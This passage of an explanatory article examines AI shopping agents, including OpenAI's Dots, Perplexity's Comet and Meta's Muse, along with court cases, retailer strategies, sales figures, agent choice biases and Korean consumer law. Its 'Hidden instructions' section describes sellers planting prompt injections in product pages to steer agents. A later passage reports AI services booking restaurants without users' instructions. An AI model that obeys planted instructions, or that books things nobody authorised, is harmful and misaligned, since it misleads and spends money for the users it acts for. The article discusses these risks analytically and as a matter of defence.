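The comparison with a browser is imperfect, because an ordinary browser doesn't choose which button to press. EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case, still thinks the court was right, because users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. That seems a sensible reading of a law about break-ins, but such a law is a clumsy way to decide what software people may use with their own accounts. On the public interest, Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

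On 18 August, Amazon asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It called the agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, and argued that the ruling took control away from website owners. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

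Perplexity can therefore keep shopping on Amazon for its users without breaching a court order. But the appeal concerned only the injunction, so Amazon could still win the lawsuit with better evidence. The judges also limited their ruling to the facts before them and set no general rule for AI agents, according to Retail Insight Network.

### Would the ruling protect Dots?

A Dot normally uses its own cloud computer, so its requests reach a shop from OpenAI's machines. If the ruling depends on which computer contacts the shop, OpenAI is in a weaker position than Perplexity.

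EFF's argument depends more on who operates the tool, which would help OpenAI. An always-on agent is still a harder case, because someone who asks Comet for headphones is sitting at the browser, while someone who asked a Dot in October to watch the price may have forgotten about it by December. With permission, a Dot can also work on the user's laptop, which would make it much more like Comet. The August ruling leaves open whether the legality of buying the same headphones could depend on whether the Dot was working on the user's laptop, though that would be odd.

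The ruling also doesn't force a shop to admit agents. It is limited to one agent's design, and a shop doesn't need a statute to refuse a login. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in concluding that retailers now face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar". On 22 September, less than two weeks after Amazon's latest defeat, ZDNet Korea reported that Amazon had blocked purchases through Meta's agent, Muse.

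Amazon had also asked Meta to leave it out of Muse. It says agents that buy for customers should respect a seller's right to decide whether to take part. That is reasonable, but Amazon is testing its own agent, Buy for Me, which orders goods from sellers that aren't on Amazon. ZDNet Korea doesn't report whether those sellers have to agree first. If they don't, Amazon is breaking the principle it wants Meta to follow. Naver plans to expand its agent through partnerships, which avoids this problem.

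Although American rulings don't bind Korean courts, Amazon's experience suggests that Coupang would get quicker results from its terms and technical blocks than from suing an agent's maker. Amazon has spent a year in court without keeping Comet out, but Amazon blocked Muse within weeks of that agent's release.

### Walmart's second attempt

Walmart agreed in October 2025 to sell through ChatGPT with Instant Checkout, which let customers pay without leaving the chat. Doug McMillon, then Walmart's chief executive, hoped to replace the search bar and its long list of results with something "multimedia, personalised and contextual", according to *Walmart partners OpenAI to provide instant checkout* (Rogerson, 2025). The company expected people to use the service to plan meals and restock household goods.

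The sales disappointed Walmart. By March 2026, early signs suggested that shoppers still preferred to check out in the usual way, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). Walmart and the clothing company Gap also differed on who should control the checkout.

Weak sales inside a chat could have at least two causes. Customers may dislike paying there, especially for a weekly shop, when they want to see their usual items, the delivery times and the running total. Or they may not be ready to buy, since someone asking a chatbot about televisions might still be weeks from choosing one. Both would lower the conversion rate (the share of visits that end in a purchase), but moving the checkout to the shop's own site would help only with the first.

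Walmart's newer approach gives it more control over how agents order. On 21 October 2026 it announced Agent Gateway, which lets outside agents place orders, and Agent Profiles, where customers set what each agent may do. A customer can require approval for every order or let an agent buy up to a fixed amount. An agent's orders appear separately from the customer's own.

ZDNet Korea reports that the gateway was starting as a test for companies and developers, and that the profiles were due in November. Walmart also has its own assistant, Sparky, and connections with ChatGPT, Muse and Google's Gemini. The article doesn't link the new system to the poor sales in ChatGPT, so it may not be a direct response to them.

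With ChatGPT Wallet, the customer approves a purchase on OpenAI's screen, and the shop has to trust that this happened. With Agent Profiles, Walmart has the customer's instructions itself. If a customer let an agent spend up to $100 on groceries and a misleading web page led it to order a $400 speaker, Walmart could stop the order. The limit wouldn't prevent an order for the wrong brand of coffee, but the separate order history would make the mistake easier to find.

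Walmart's approach would answer one of the Korean platforms' better objections, that they can't tell what a customer has authorized an agent to do. Naver or Coupang could let customers record their instructions in the same way and refuse any agent request that goes beyond them. But this wouldn't make up for lost advertising, so a platform worried mainly about that would have little reason to copy Walmart.

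Whether a shop welcomes agents seems to depend more on whether customers already come to it first than on how big the company is. Walmart is one of the world's largest retailers, but it has a reason to welcome agents because it sells less online than Amazon. When a customer starts in ChatGPT instead of on Amazon, Walmart has a chance of winning the sale. Gmarket is in a similar position with Coupang, at a much smaller scale.

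### A £60 Christmas dinner

OpenAI released Dots in Britain on 2 December with seven partners. The retailers are Tesco, Marks & Spencer, John Lewis and JD Sports. The others are MoneySuperMarket (price comparison), Checkatrade (finding tradespeople) and OpenTable (restaurant bookings).

송 reports that at the launch event, OpenAI used the example of a Christmas dinner for six from Tesco for £60 (about 103,000 won). The Dot compares products, fills the cart and stops just before payment, which British users still have to make themselves. Tech.eu's *OpenAI rolls out AI assistant dots in UK* (2026), however, describes Dots as able to carry out tasks such as booking a flight without supervision.

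A budget of £10 a head makes this a good test of an agent, because the Dot has to plan a menu, work out quantities for six and keep a running total. If the turkey costs £25, there is £35 left for the vegetables, gravy, pudding and drinks. If the cart then comes to £64, the Dot has to remove something. Its memory could be useful here, since a family that never finishes the pudding would choose differently from one that loves it. The customer can correct the choice before paying, though they may have 20 items to check.

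A Dot also has to get the total right. Business Quarter's *British retailers explore AI-powered shopping channels* (2026) points out that retailers will have to keep product information consistent between their own sites and outside services, which is difficult when stock and promotional prices change often. Tesco also charges members of its Clubcard loyalty scheme less for many products. A Dot without access to a customer's account might show a total of £64 for a dinner that would cost less than £60 once the customer signs in. In Christmas week, a full cart is also of limited use if the customer can't get a delivery slot.

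The retailers' own ambitions sound modest. *Santa's little helper* (More About Advertising, 2026) quotes a Tesco executive who is "interested in how these technologies can help customers save time", and reports that John Lewis hopes Dots will help people find presents, party outfits and ideas for their homes. None of the retailers has disclosed financial terms or expected sales.

Dots is only one of the British retailers' experiments. Tesco has released its own shopping assistant to customers after an internal trial. JD Sports had already begun letting US customers buy its products through ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, according to Retail Week's *How UK consumers shopped with AI over Christmas*. Like Olive Young with Tiki, these retailers can try OpenAI's agent without relying on it.

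In an OpenAI survey of people in Britain, 53% wanted a personal assistant to help them track Christmas budgets, 51% wanted help with food shopping and preparation, and 48% wanted help returning items in time. A company's survey about its own product is weak evidence of demand, but the last answer is interesting because returns happen after the cart has been filled. An always-on agent could remind someone to return an unwanted jumper before the deadline.

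### Britain and Korea compared

The British and Korean arrangements are similar at the checkout and differ more in which companies take part.

| | Britain | Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | Seven | Eight |
| Groceries | Tesco | Kurly |
| Other shopping | Clothes, home goods, sportswear | Cosmetics, clothes, books, a general marketplace |
| Services | Price comparison, tradespeople, restaurant bookings | Restaurant delivery, places to stay, package holidays |
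| Filling the cart | Yes at Tesco | Yes at Olive Young, reportedly at Gmarket, unclear elsewhere |
| Payment | By the customer | By the customer, with conflicting reports about Gmarket |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Not available | Not available |
| Financial terms | Not disclosed | None reported |

Tesco is Britain's largest supermarket, so many British users can send a Dot to the shop where they already buy their food. Most Koreans would have to try a less familiar shop, because Coupang, the country's largest online shop, isn't a partner. OpenAI has signed up well-known shops in both countries, but Britain's largest online shop, Amazon, isn't a partner there either.

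For a user who wants dinner for six, the important difference may be at Kurly, the closest Korean counterpart to Tesco. It is still unclear whether a Dot can fill a cart there. If it can, a Korean host gets much the same help as a British one.

British retailers may also find it easier to compare agents, because Meta introduced AI shopping features in Britain before Dots arrived. A shop can see which company sends it more customers before committing to either.

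## Does it make shopping easier and more personal?

A shopping agent can be convenient without being personal, and vice versa. One that reorders the same bottled water every month saves its user time without knowing much about them. Another might find a blouse that suits its user very well, but only after a conversation that takes longer than a trip to the shop.

Most of the available figures measure how many people reach a shop through AI and how many of them buy, not whether shopping is easier or more personal. Companies often present these figures as signs that AI shopping works.

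### Visits to Korean brand shops

iNews24 reports that Cafe24 counted about 850,000 visits to Korean brand shops from generative AI services in the second quarter of 2026, 72% more than a year earlier.

Some of this growth probably came from more people using chatbots. ChatGPT's monthly audience in Korea grew by 43.8% in the year to October. If it grew at a similar rate in the year to the spring, visits per user rose by only about 20%. This is a rough estimate, because the periods differ and Cafe24 also counts visits from other AI services.

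At the 30 shops with the most visits from AI chatbots, 57.4% of those visitors went straight to a product page. This is the best sign of convenience in Cafe24's data, since the chatbot had apparently already done the searching. But the chatbot may have sent some of them to the wrong product, and the data don't show how many people bought anything.

Visit counts can also miss sales that AI helped to make. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) gives the example of a woman who discovers a new shop through an agent's comparison. If she buys there a week later on her phone, the shop may be unable to tell that an agent sent her.

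### Dongwon Mall's assistant

Dongwon Mall, the online shop of the food company Dongwon F&B, launched its own AI assistant in May. The company analysed about 12 million visits to the shop from May to October and found that customers bought something in 16.2% of the visits in which they used the assistant (윤, 2026, *'AI 점원' 쓰니 구매전환율 10.8배…동원F&B, 자사몰 경쟁력 키운다*). This was 10.8 times the rate for other visits, which implies that customers bought something in 1.5% of those.

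Customers choose whether to use the assistant, and many of those who do may already intend to buy something, so we can't conclude that it makes people 10.8 times as likely to buy. For example, a customer who asks it how much more they have to spend to get free delivery probably already has something in their cart.

This effect could be large. Suppose that, with or without the assistant, people who come to buy make a purchase in 30% of their sessions and people who are just browsing do so in 1%. If people who come to buy account for 52% of sessions with the assistant and 2% of sessions without it, the conversion rates are about 16% and 1.6%. That gap is almost as large as Dongwon's, even though the assistant has no effect in this example.

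For this explanation to hold in the example, however, ready buyers would have to use the assistant in 96% of their sessions, because customers used it in about half of all sessions. That seems too high if using it means typing a question. It is more believable if Dongwon also counts taps on the product-page buttons that offer questions about delivery dates, reviews and other pack sizes.

Another of Dongwon's figures suggests a broad definition of use. Until October, customers could open the assistant only through an icon in the corner of the screen. Dongwon then added it to the search bar and results pages on mobile phones, and 5.6 times as many members used it over the next 15 days as in the 15 days before. Even if every session after the change featured the assistant, at most 18% did just before it. The share over the six months would then be less than a third, not half. This calculation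 assumes steady traffic and a constant number of sessions per user, so the figures don't strictly contradict each other, but Dongwon should explain what it counts as use.

A better test would offer the assistant to a random half of visitors and compare the two halves, including visitors who ignored it. I expect some benefit, because the assistant can sort similar soups into cheap, expensive and bulk options, so shoppers don't have to open several pages.

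Even that test would measure sales, though, and a sale isn't always good for the customer. When someone looking at dried seaweed asks what else to buy, the assistant recommends instant rice or tuna. If they buy tuna they don't need, it counts toward the conversion rate the same as a useful purchase.

### Who bought through an agent on Black Friday?

The best figures on purchases by agents come from the American sales weekend from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. On 6 December, 송 reported in Korea that AI accounted for less than 1% of Black Friday payments.

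Ndidi Oteh, who runs Accenture Song, part of the consulting firm Accenture, made a similar claim. *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Oteh saying that agents made fewer than 1% of American purchases that weekend. Oteh said this on 7 December, so 송 must have used another source.

That source was probably a company that processes or checks payments. Lichtenberg cites two such companies. Accertify, which screens orders for fraud, found that agents made well under 1% of purchases in its Black Friday sample, although they placed at least one order at 55% of the retailers. Adyen, a payment company, found that agents made less than 0.5% of the transactions it processed over the weekend. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) had reported a share below 1% two days before 송's article.

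The true share of orders placed by agents may be far below 1%. Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, puts it at about one order in 6,150, or 0.016%. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in agents' orders over the weekend. That is 0.05% of the $40 billion Stripe processed in total over the same weekend in 2025, and the true share is a little lower if Stripe's total has grown.

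Stripe's share is by value and Manic's is by number of orders, so the two can differ. Agents' orders are also larger. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which uses data from the fraud-prevention company's own network of shops, found that they average $218, compared with $98 when people buy directly. Travel orders raise that average because they average $509, while food delivery orders average $119.

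The first people to use an agent may have more money or enjoy shopping more, so the larger orders don't show that agents persuade people to spend more. PYMNTS's *Black Friday’s Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (2026) found that people who used AI for most or all of their Black Friday purchases expected to spend 46% more than average, but they also started with bigger budgets.

### Why other AI figures are so much larger

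Before the holiday season, the software company Salesforce forecast that AI would drive $75.8 billion, or 21%, of the $357 billion that shoppers would spend worldwide during the week. That share is more than a thousand times Manic's. Both figures can be right because Salesforce's covers purchases in which AI played some part, while Manic's covers only orders that an agent placed. If someone asks ChatGPT about headphones and then buys them on a shop's website, only a figure like Salesforce's includes the sale.

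Growth figures are even easier to misread. Forter says agents placed 197 times as many orders as in the 2025 peak season, but doesn't give the number of orders in either year. If agents placed one in every million orders last year, that increase would bring them to only about one in 5,000.

The software company Adobe found that AI sent 91% more traffic to American retail websites than a year earlier, and 1,373% more than in 2024. Those figures imply that this traffic rose by about 670% from 2024 to 2025. Growth is still fast but has slowed sharply, and some slowing is normal once a new habit is no longer rare.

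Surveys suggest that people are much happier to take an agent's advice than to let it pay. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults have used AI for a shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions. In Accenture's January survey of 25,590 people in 16 countries, 74% said they would trust a personal agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them, yet only 9% were open to fully autonomous shopping. I would give more weight to the 9%, because it is closer to what people did in November.

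But the low share of orders isn't entirely the customers' choice. Some shops block agents, and ChatGPT Wallet had been available for only two weeks, mostly to people with an expensive American subscription. Stripe's chief economist told the New York Times that the technology was three months old and that people who tried it seemed to be coming back. Oteh expects agents to make about 10% of purchases around Cyber Monday next year. That would require a 600-fold increase from Manic's figure, which seems very unlikely even after a year of growth like Forter's.

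These figures are a poor forecast for Korea. At the eight partners, the customer normally places the order, so an Olive Young purchase would not count as an agent order even if a Dot chose every item in the cart. If the surveys are right, this suits most people, who want help choosing but prefer to make the payment themselves. The way agents choose products is better evidence of whether that help is any good.

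### A place in the top row

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested this with a mock online shop, where an agent had to choose one of eight products shown in two rows of four. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. If the agent chose a product more often when it was in the top row, the product's quality couldn't be the reason, because the same product also appeared in the bottom row.

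The table uses the study's estimates from September 2025 to compare two products that differ in only one feature. A value of 2 means the agent would choose the product with the feature twice as often as the one without it, and a value below 1 means it would choose the product with the feature less often.

| Feature | Ordinary instructions | Told to ignore position | Told to ignore position and prioritise price |
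|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| "Overall Pick" label | 8.9 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| "Sponsored" label | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Price 10% higher | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

With ordinary instructions, one of the four products in the top row would have been chosen about 66% of the time, even if all eight products were equally good. A product in that row could cost roughly 40% more than an identical one below it and still be chosen as often.

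Suppose a user asks for a clothes rack, and a marketplace shows two identical racks from different sellers. The one in the top row costs 28,000 won, and the one in the bottom row costs 22,000 won. An agent like this one would choose the more expensive rack about half the time. The user would see a good rack in the cart and have no reason to suspect that the same rack was available for 6,000 won less.

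Telling the agent to ignore position reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Also telling it to prioritise price helped much more. The agent then preferred the bottom row, but only by the equivalent of about 3% of the price. So if a user mainly wants the cheapest rack, it helps to say so.

A drawback of this instruction is that the agent also gave much less weight to ratings. Without the instruction, it chose a product almost twice as often when the rating was 0.1 stars higher, but with it the advantage was small. Someone who wants a cheap rack sturdy enough for wet towels should probably give a minimum rating as well as a budget.

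The "Overall Pick" label, which a platform gives to a product it recommends, had by far the largest effect in the table. With ordinary instructions, the agent chose a product with this label almost nine times as often. It may be sensible to consider the label, since a platform knows which products customers return. But a platform could also use such a label to steer agents toward whatever earns it the most.

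Advertising had a weaker and more complicated effect. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) reports that agents are less susceptible to online advertisements designed for people. The "Sponsored" label made the agent less likely to choose a product, but if the seller's payment also bought a place in the top row, the agent would still choose that product about 1.5 times as often as an identical unlabeled one in the bottom row. Paying for position may therefore still work for merchants who worry that agents will ignore their advertisements.

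These numbers come from models that are now more than a year old, so they may not describe a current Dot. Even during the study, the top row's advantage rose from 1.4 in August to 1.9 in September under the same ordinary instructions. If a preference can change that much in a month, shoppers can't learn to correct for it, and a test from last spring is weak evidence about the agent they use now.

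A product's position also matters more when agents use ordinary web pages. In the week of Black Friday, 80% of the agent orders on Forter's network went through shops' own pages, up from 15% in early September. Much of the change probably came from Meta's Muse, which appeared on the network in late September and soon placed about half of the orders. A Dot that uses a Korean partner's plugin receives a list of products instead of a grid, but it may still prefer the first ones, and the shop decides which come first.

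People also tend to choose from the top of a page, especially when they are tired. An agent that moderately favors products near the top could still choose better than a tired user if it reads all eight descriptions and the user reads only two. The study compared an agent's choices across different pages, so it doesn't show whether a person would have chosen better.

### Descriptions written for the agent

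Sellers can also change what an agent reads. Korean companies have begun doing this openly through generative engine optimisation, which means organising product information so that AI systems interpret it correctly and recommend the products. Pulmuone has built its catalogue for AI, and iNews24 reports that the fashion company LF is linking brand information that was scattered across its website and social media.

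This is often good for customers, because an agent may otherwise miss a suitable product.

A seller can describe any shampoo as suitable for dry scalps. If a seller notices that people often ask their agents for a gentle shampoo under 15,000 won for a dry scalp, the seller can rewrite an ordinary shampoo's description to match that request almost word for word. The shampoo is the same, but it now seems to fit the request perfectly, so the agent may rank it above a better one with a plain description.

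Sellers have always exaggerated to human customers too, but an agent makes it easier to learn which exaggerations work. Testing descriptions on real customers would take months, while a seller can give an agent the same request hundreds of times with different descriptions and keep the one that works best.

Reviews offer some protection, since buyers will complain if the shampoo is harsh. In the experiment, an agent with ordinary instructions gave a rating 0.1 stars higher as much weight as a price about 25% lower. But this weighting makes a good rating very valuable to a dishonest seller. Naver's restriction on reviews by Pickle therefore protects agents as well as people, because one agent's invented review could mislead another agent.

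A shop could require evidence for claims such as "suitable for dry scalps", and give agents the ingredients along with the seller's description. This is easier for a shop that selects its own stock than for an open marketplace such as Gmarket. A user can also ask the Dot why it chose a product. If the only reason is a phrase from the seller's description, the user should look at the reviews.

### Hidden instructions

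A dishonest seller can go further and use prompt injection, hiding instructions for the agent in a product page. An agent given false information about the shampoo still works on its user's request, but a seller who hides instructions is trying to make it carry out the seller's request instead.

A page for a phone charger might contain an instruction for any agent reading it to treat this charger as the best choice. If the agent follows it, the user gets a shortlist with that charger at the top and a plausible explanation of its advantages. The user can check the price and delivery date before paying, but both may be accurate even if the recommendation is bad. OpenAI's auto-review may not catch the problem either, because it looks for risky actions rather than bad recommendations.

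Plugins limit what an agent can do, but the information they send may still contain hidden instructions written by a seller. Shops could scan descriptions for such instructions before sending the text to an agent. Gmarket has more reason to do this than Kyobo Book Centre because far more people can add text to Gmarket's catalogue.

### How to measure convenience

A fair test of convenience would measure how much time an errand takes the user, not how long the agent works on it.

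The time a Dot saves depends on how long the user spends checking and correcting the cart. Suppose someone hosting a dinner needs 25 minutes to choose 20 ingredients at Kurly. If a Dot could fill the cart there, checking it might take five minutes, saving the host 20 minutes. But if three ingredients are wrong and each takes three minutes to replace, the saving falls to 11 minutes. If the host notices a missing ingredient only when the guests arrive, using the Dot has probably taken more time than it saved.

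Researchers could give several hundred people the same errands, choose at random who uses a Dot, and compare how long each person takes, including time spent on returns. They should test several kinds of errand, because the results will probably differ a lot between them. Some people also enjoy shopping, and one marketing director told the New York Times that it is "not really a problem to be solved". That is probably much more true of buying an outfit for a wedding than of buying toilet paper.

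### How to measure personalisation

A test of personalisation has to show that a recommendation suits the user better than it would suit someone else. It isn't enough for the user to like it, because most people like a popular, well-reviewed face mask.

Researchers could test whether a Dot's memory makes shopping more personal by showing each person three shortlists for the same request, without revealing how they were made. The first would come from the person's own Dot, the second from a new Dot with no memory, and the third from a Dot that remembers someone else. The memory helps if people prefer their own Dot's list, but adds nothing if they choose equally often from all three. The researchers should ask again a month later, since people may never wear a blouse they liked on screen.

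The mock-shop experiment provides some evidence for a simpler kind of personalisation, in which an agent adapts to what a user tells it. When the instructions gave priority to price, the agent became more than three times as sensitive to it, though agents sometimes adapt too far. The experiment didn't test whether months of memory help an agent choose without being told what the user wants. A new Dot can't offer that kind of personalisation, which also requires the user to give up the most privacy.

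Simulations make it easier to measure how well a purchase suits a customer, because researchers decide what each simulated customer wants. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation from Microsoft, lets customers' agents search for businesses, ask them questions, negotiate and buy. Researchers can calculate how well each customer did and test whether a business can manipulate the agents. Fit is harder to measure for real shoppers, who often don't know what they want until they see it.

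A newer simulation, *BazaarBench* (2026), is useful for studying the privacy risks. It models a second-hand market in which AI agents act for both buyers and sellers, using 20,367 real eBay listings priced from $1 to $5,000. A language model gives each agent a profession, a communication style, memories and a history of earlier deals. Some of the simulated photos contain sensitive details, and a character's level of privacy affects what its photos show. Dots has a similar problem, because a photo of a coat can also show a letter with the owner's address on the table behind it.

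The researchers built three versions of the market with the same items but different characters, histories and stock. This was sensible, since a result that appears with only one set of invented people may not mean much.

None of these experiments or sales figures covers Dots at the eight Korean partners. The partnerships were only days old in early December, so there had been little time for careful testing. Nam's attempt at Coupang and the early reviews, which were mostly about office work, are no substitute for such testing.

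The partners could produce some of the missing evidence. Olive Young could check whether customers remove or return items more often when a Dot filled the cart than when they filled it themselves. The comparison would have Dongwon's problem, because people who use Dots differ from those who don't. But removals and returns would at least show something about whether customers got what they wanted, which a conversion rate doesn't.

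## Who answers when an agent buys the wrong thing in Korea

On 30 November 2026, Korea's Fair Trade Commission and the Korea Consumer Agency, a public body that helps settle consumer disputes, published a survey of 2,000 adults who had used AI products in the past year. iNews24 reports that 70.3% said they had experienced a problem in an AI-related transaction.

*AI 이용자 10명 중 7명 거래 과정서 불만·피해…공정위, 내년 가상인물 광고 점검* (김, 2026) describes the 70% figure as covering both complaints and actual harm, whether people were buying something or just using information. The figure may therefore include someone who uses AI every day and once got the wrong opening hours for a shop, as well as someone who lost the price of a holiday. It doesn't mean that 70% of purchases involving AI go wrong.

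안 and 최 (2026), in *[아이!써치] ②소비자 64% "생성형 AI, 답변 부정확"⋯결제는 '月 2만원 미만' 최다*, report that in a private survey of 802 adults in October, 64% were unhappy with inaccurate answers from generative AI, 53% with privacy and security, and 51% with the cost.

Consumers are also not very good at catching inaccurate answers. In the official survey, they scored above 80 out of 100 for knowing how to use AI but below 60 for evaluating the information it gave them, according to 이데일리's *“AI 쓸 줄은 알지만 검증은 서툴러”…소비자 역량 63점* (2026). If a customer acts on an agent's mistake without checking it, there may be no one who has to compensate them.

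While watching a travel platform demonstrate its AI service on 2 December, an iNews24 reporter wondered what would happen if the AI said a place to stay had two levels and the traveller arrived to find only one. The platform told the reporter that it was planning compensation for customers harmed by its AI's errors. Responsibility is harder to assign with Dots because the AI belongs to a different company from the platform.

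### A room with one level

Suppose a user asks a Dot for a two-level room by the sea. The Dot recommends a room on a booking platform such as NOL, and the user books it there for two nights at 240,000 won, but the room has only one level.

The relevant laws predate the widespread use of shopping agents, so how they apply to a Dot is open to interpretation until a court or regulator decides a case. The consumer, payment and privacy rules were in force in 2025, and the AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Parliament amends these laws often, so anyone with a dispute should check the current text.

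What the listing said matters most. If it promised two levels, the user has a strong claim against the lodging. Article 17 of the E-Commerce Act, Korea's main law on online purchases, lets customers withdraw from a purchase that differs from its advertisement or the contract. They must withdraw within three months of receiving the purchase and within 30 days of when they discovered, or could have discovered, the difference. A "no refunds" label on the booking shouldn't take away this right.

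The right is less clear once the user has slept in the room. Under the Act, a seller can charge for the benefit a customer got from partial use, so a user who stays both nights can probably expect only a partial refund. Someone who photographs the room and complains at check-in is in a better position.

If the listing correctly described one level and the Dot invented the other, the lodging's operator provided what was advertised. Article 17 also gives customers seven days to cancel without giving a reason, which could help a user who rereads the listing soon after booking. But the Act makes an exception for purchases that lose so much value over time that the seller would struggle to resell them. The operator could argue that this applies to a room for the coming weekend. The user's claim is weak after they have arrived.

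For most goods, the seven-day right of return lets users undo an agent's mistakes. A user who dislikes a blouse from Musinsa can usually send it back for the price of postage, and nobody has to work out whether the user, the Dot or the shop was to blame. The right helps much less with used cosmetics, fresh groceries from Kurly or a hot meal from Yogiyo. A sensible agent would therefore check more carefully before recommending a room or a meal than a blouse.

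The booking platform probably doesn't have to refund the user just because the lodging's listing was false. Under Article 20 of the E-Commerce Act, a platform that only connects buyers with sellers must tell customers that it isn't the seller. If it doesn't, it shares liability for losses that the seller causes deliberately or through carelessness. Large Korean platforms generally display the notice. In 2023, the Supreme Court similarly treated the lodgings listed on Booking.com, rather than Booking.com itself, as the parties offering non-refundable rates.

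The platform still has to identify the seller and help deal with complaints. It could also be liable if it supplied the false detail itself, for example in an AI summary of guests' reviews, because it would have made its own claim about the room. This may be why the platform in iNews24's article is planning compensation. But its plan concerns its own AI, and wouldn't obviously help a customer whom ChatGPT had misled.

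OpenAI didn't sell the room, so the user would have to argue that OpenAI provided its service carelessly. Under the Civil Act, the user would generally have to show that OpenAI was at fault and that this caused a loss. OpenAI could reply that it warns users about mistakes and that the correct listing was in front of the user during booking. Korean courts reduce damages when the person claiming them was also careless.

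The loss may also be small. If 240,000 won is a normal price for the one-level room, the user got a room worth what they paid and missed only the upper level they were looking forward to. Few people would sue a foreign company over that, even with a good chance of winning.

OpenAI might count as an intermediary under the E-Commerce Act. The definition covers companies that run a marketplace, and can also include some that pass on product information or take orders under their own name. A Dot that compares rooms and fills carts comes close to this. If the Fair Trade Commission classed OpenAI as an intermediary, the company would have to tell users that it isn't the seller and help resolve complaints. Even then, the user couldn't recover the money merely because the Dot was wrong, since an intermediary shares liability only for losses the seller causes.

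The AI Basic Act adds little for this traveller. Article 31 requires companies to tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI and to label what the AI produces, but someone who asked ChatGPT for a room already knows they are using AI. The Act imposes stricter duties on AI in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, but not in shopping. A company that fails to notify users can face a fine of up to 30 million won, though the traveller wouldn't receive any of it. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

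### If the Dot placed the order

Now suppose the Dot booked the room itself. Customers at the Korean partners normally place their own orders, though Gmarket may be an exception.

Article 7 of the Framework Act on Electronic Documents and Transactions treats a statement that a computer program sends automatically as coming from the person the program acts for. So the user can't get out of the booking merely by arguing that they never agreed to this particular room, or that software isn't a person and so can't represent them in law as a human travel agent can.

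Lawmakers probably had simpler programs in mind, such as one that reorders stock when a warehouse runs low. But the rule would probably still bind a user who told a Dot to "book me a two-level room". The lodging received an ordinary order from the user's account and couldn't have known that the user wanted two levels.

The user could also try to cancel the contract because of a mistake. Article 109 of the Civil Act allows this if the mistake concerns an important part of the contract and the person wasn't grossly careless. Courts are more reluctant when the mistake is only about the reason for buying, unless the other side caused it or the reason became part of the contract. The user's chances would therefore be better if the Dot had written "two-level room, please" in the special requests box and the lodging had confirmed the booking without correcting it.

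The user has a more sympathetic case if they asked only for a comparison and the Dot booked anyway, but the lodging can't tell that booking from one the user wanted. 서울신문 reported in November that some AI services had made restaurant bookings without users' instructions, and that responsibility and redress remained unclear.

The law on electronic documents gives a recipient less protection if it knew, or should have known, that a message didn't come from its supposed sender. For example, if a shop has approved an agent only for searching but accepts an order from it, the user can argue that the shop should have noticed. A shop that can't tell agents from customers has a better excuse. Shops may therefore take on more responsibility when they build an official connection, though there is no explicit rule on this for agents.

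Article 7 of the E-Commerce Act requires shops to let customers check and correct an order before they pay, which catches slips such as ordering ten bottles instead of one. But an agent can click through the confirmation page without anyone reading it, so the shop can comply without the customer benefiting. With an approval screen like the one in ChatGPT Wallet, a person would again see the order before payment.

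### Can the payment company refund it?

Article 9 of the Electronic Financial Transactions Act makes banks and payment companies responsible for certain losses, including those from forged credentials, faults in sending or processing a payment, and credentials obtained by breaking into a device or network.

A Dot booking a room before the user wanted it to doesn't fit any of these well. Nobody forged a password or broke into anything, the payment system worked properly, and the user had given the Dot access to the account.

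The payment company might even blame the user for that. The Act's decree treats letting a third party use one's credentials as gross negligence, and a company whose terms provide for it can then pass some or all of the loss to the customer. The rule makes sense for someone who lends a bank card to a stranger, but it would be harsh on someone who let a Dot use a saved payment method at a shop that had invited the Dot. The company could still argue that the wording covers that case.

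A user has a better case if hidden instructions on a web page made the agent pay, because an outsider caused the payment. But the Act covers credentials obtained by breaking in, and this outsider would have misled the agent without obtaining a password, so a court could read the Act either way.

The user should report the payment immediately in any case. A payment company must investigate an error a customer reports and give its findings within two weeks, but a payment that correctly followed the Dot's instructions may not count as an error.

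Paying by credit card in instalments could be another way to avoid part of the cost. Under the Installment Transactions Act, a customer who buys something for at least 200,000 won in three or more instalments over at least two months can refuse to pay the remaining instalments if the seller doesn't provide what it promised. The 240,000-won room could qualify if the listing was false, but not if only the Dot made a mistake.

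### Evidence and personal data

All these claims depend on evidence of what the user asked for, what the Dot read and what it did. The ChatGPT conversation should contain the request, but the lodging may have changed its listing since the booking. A screenshot of the listing taken before the trip would help, especially if the user chose the room for a single feature.

The Personal Information Protection Act may help with the rest, because it gives people the right to see the personal data a company holds about them. Records of a Dot's searches for its user would probably count as personal data, at least in part, so the user could ask OpenAI for them. They should do this before deleting the Dot, since deletion could destroy useful evidence. The Act also gives people a right to request deletion of their data. However, a user can erase a single memory only by deleting the Dot and everything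 it has stored, and it is doubtful that this is a satisfactory way to provide that right.

Under Article 28-8, a company in Korea needs a specific legal ground to send personal data abroad, such as the person's separate consent. It can also rely on a contract that requires a foreign company to process or store the data, if it tells the customer about the arrangement. NOL would need such a ground to send a user's past bookings to a Dot on a server abroad.

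A search for two-level rooms doesn't need the user's name, so a well-designed plugin could avoid much of the problem. But a booking needs a name and phone number, and perhaps the details of friends who never agreed to give them to OpenAI. The legal position is even less clear when the agent uses a browser, because the shop may not know that an agent is involved.

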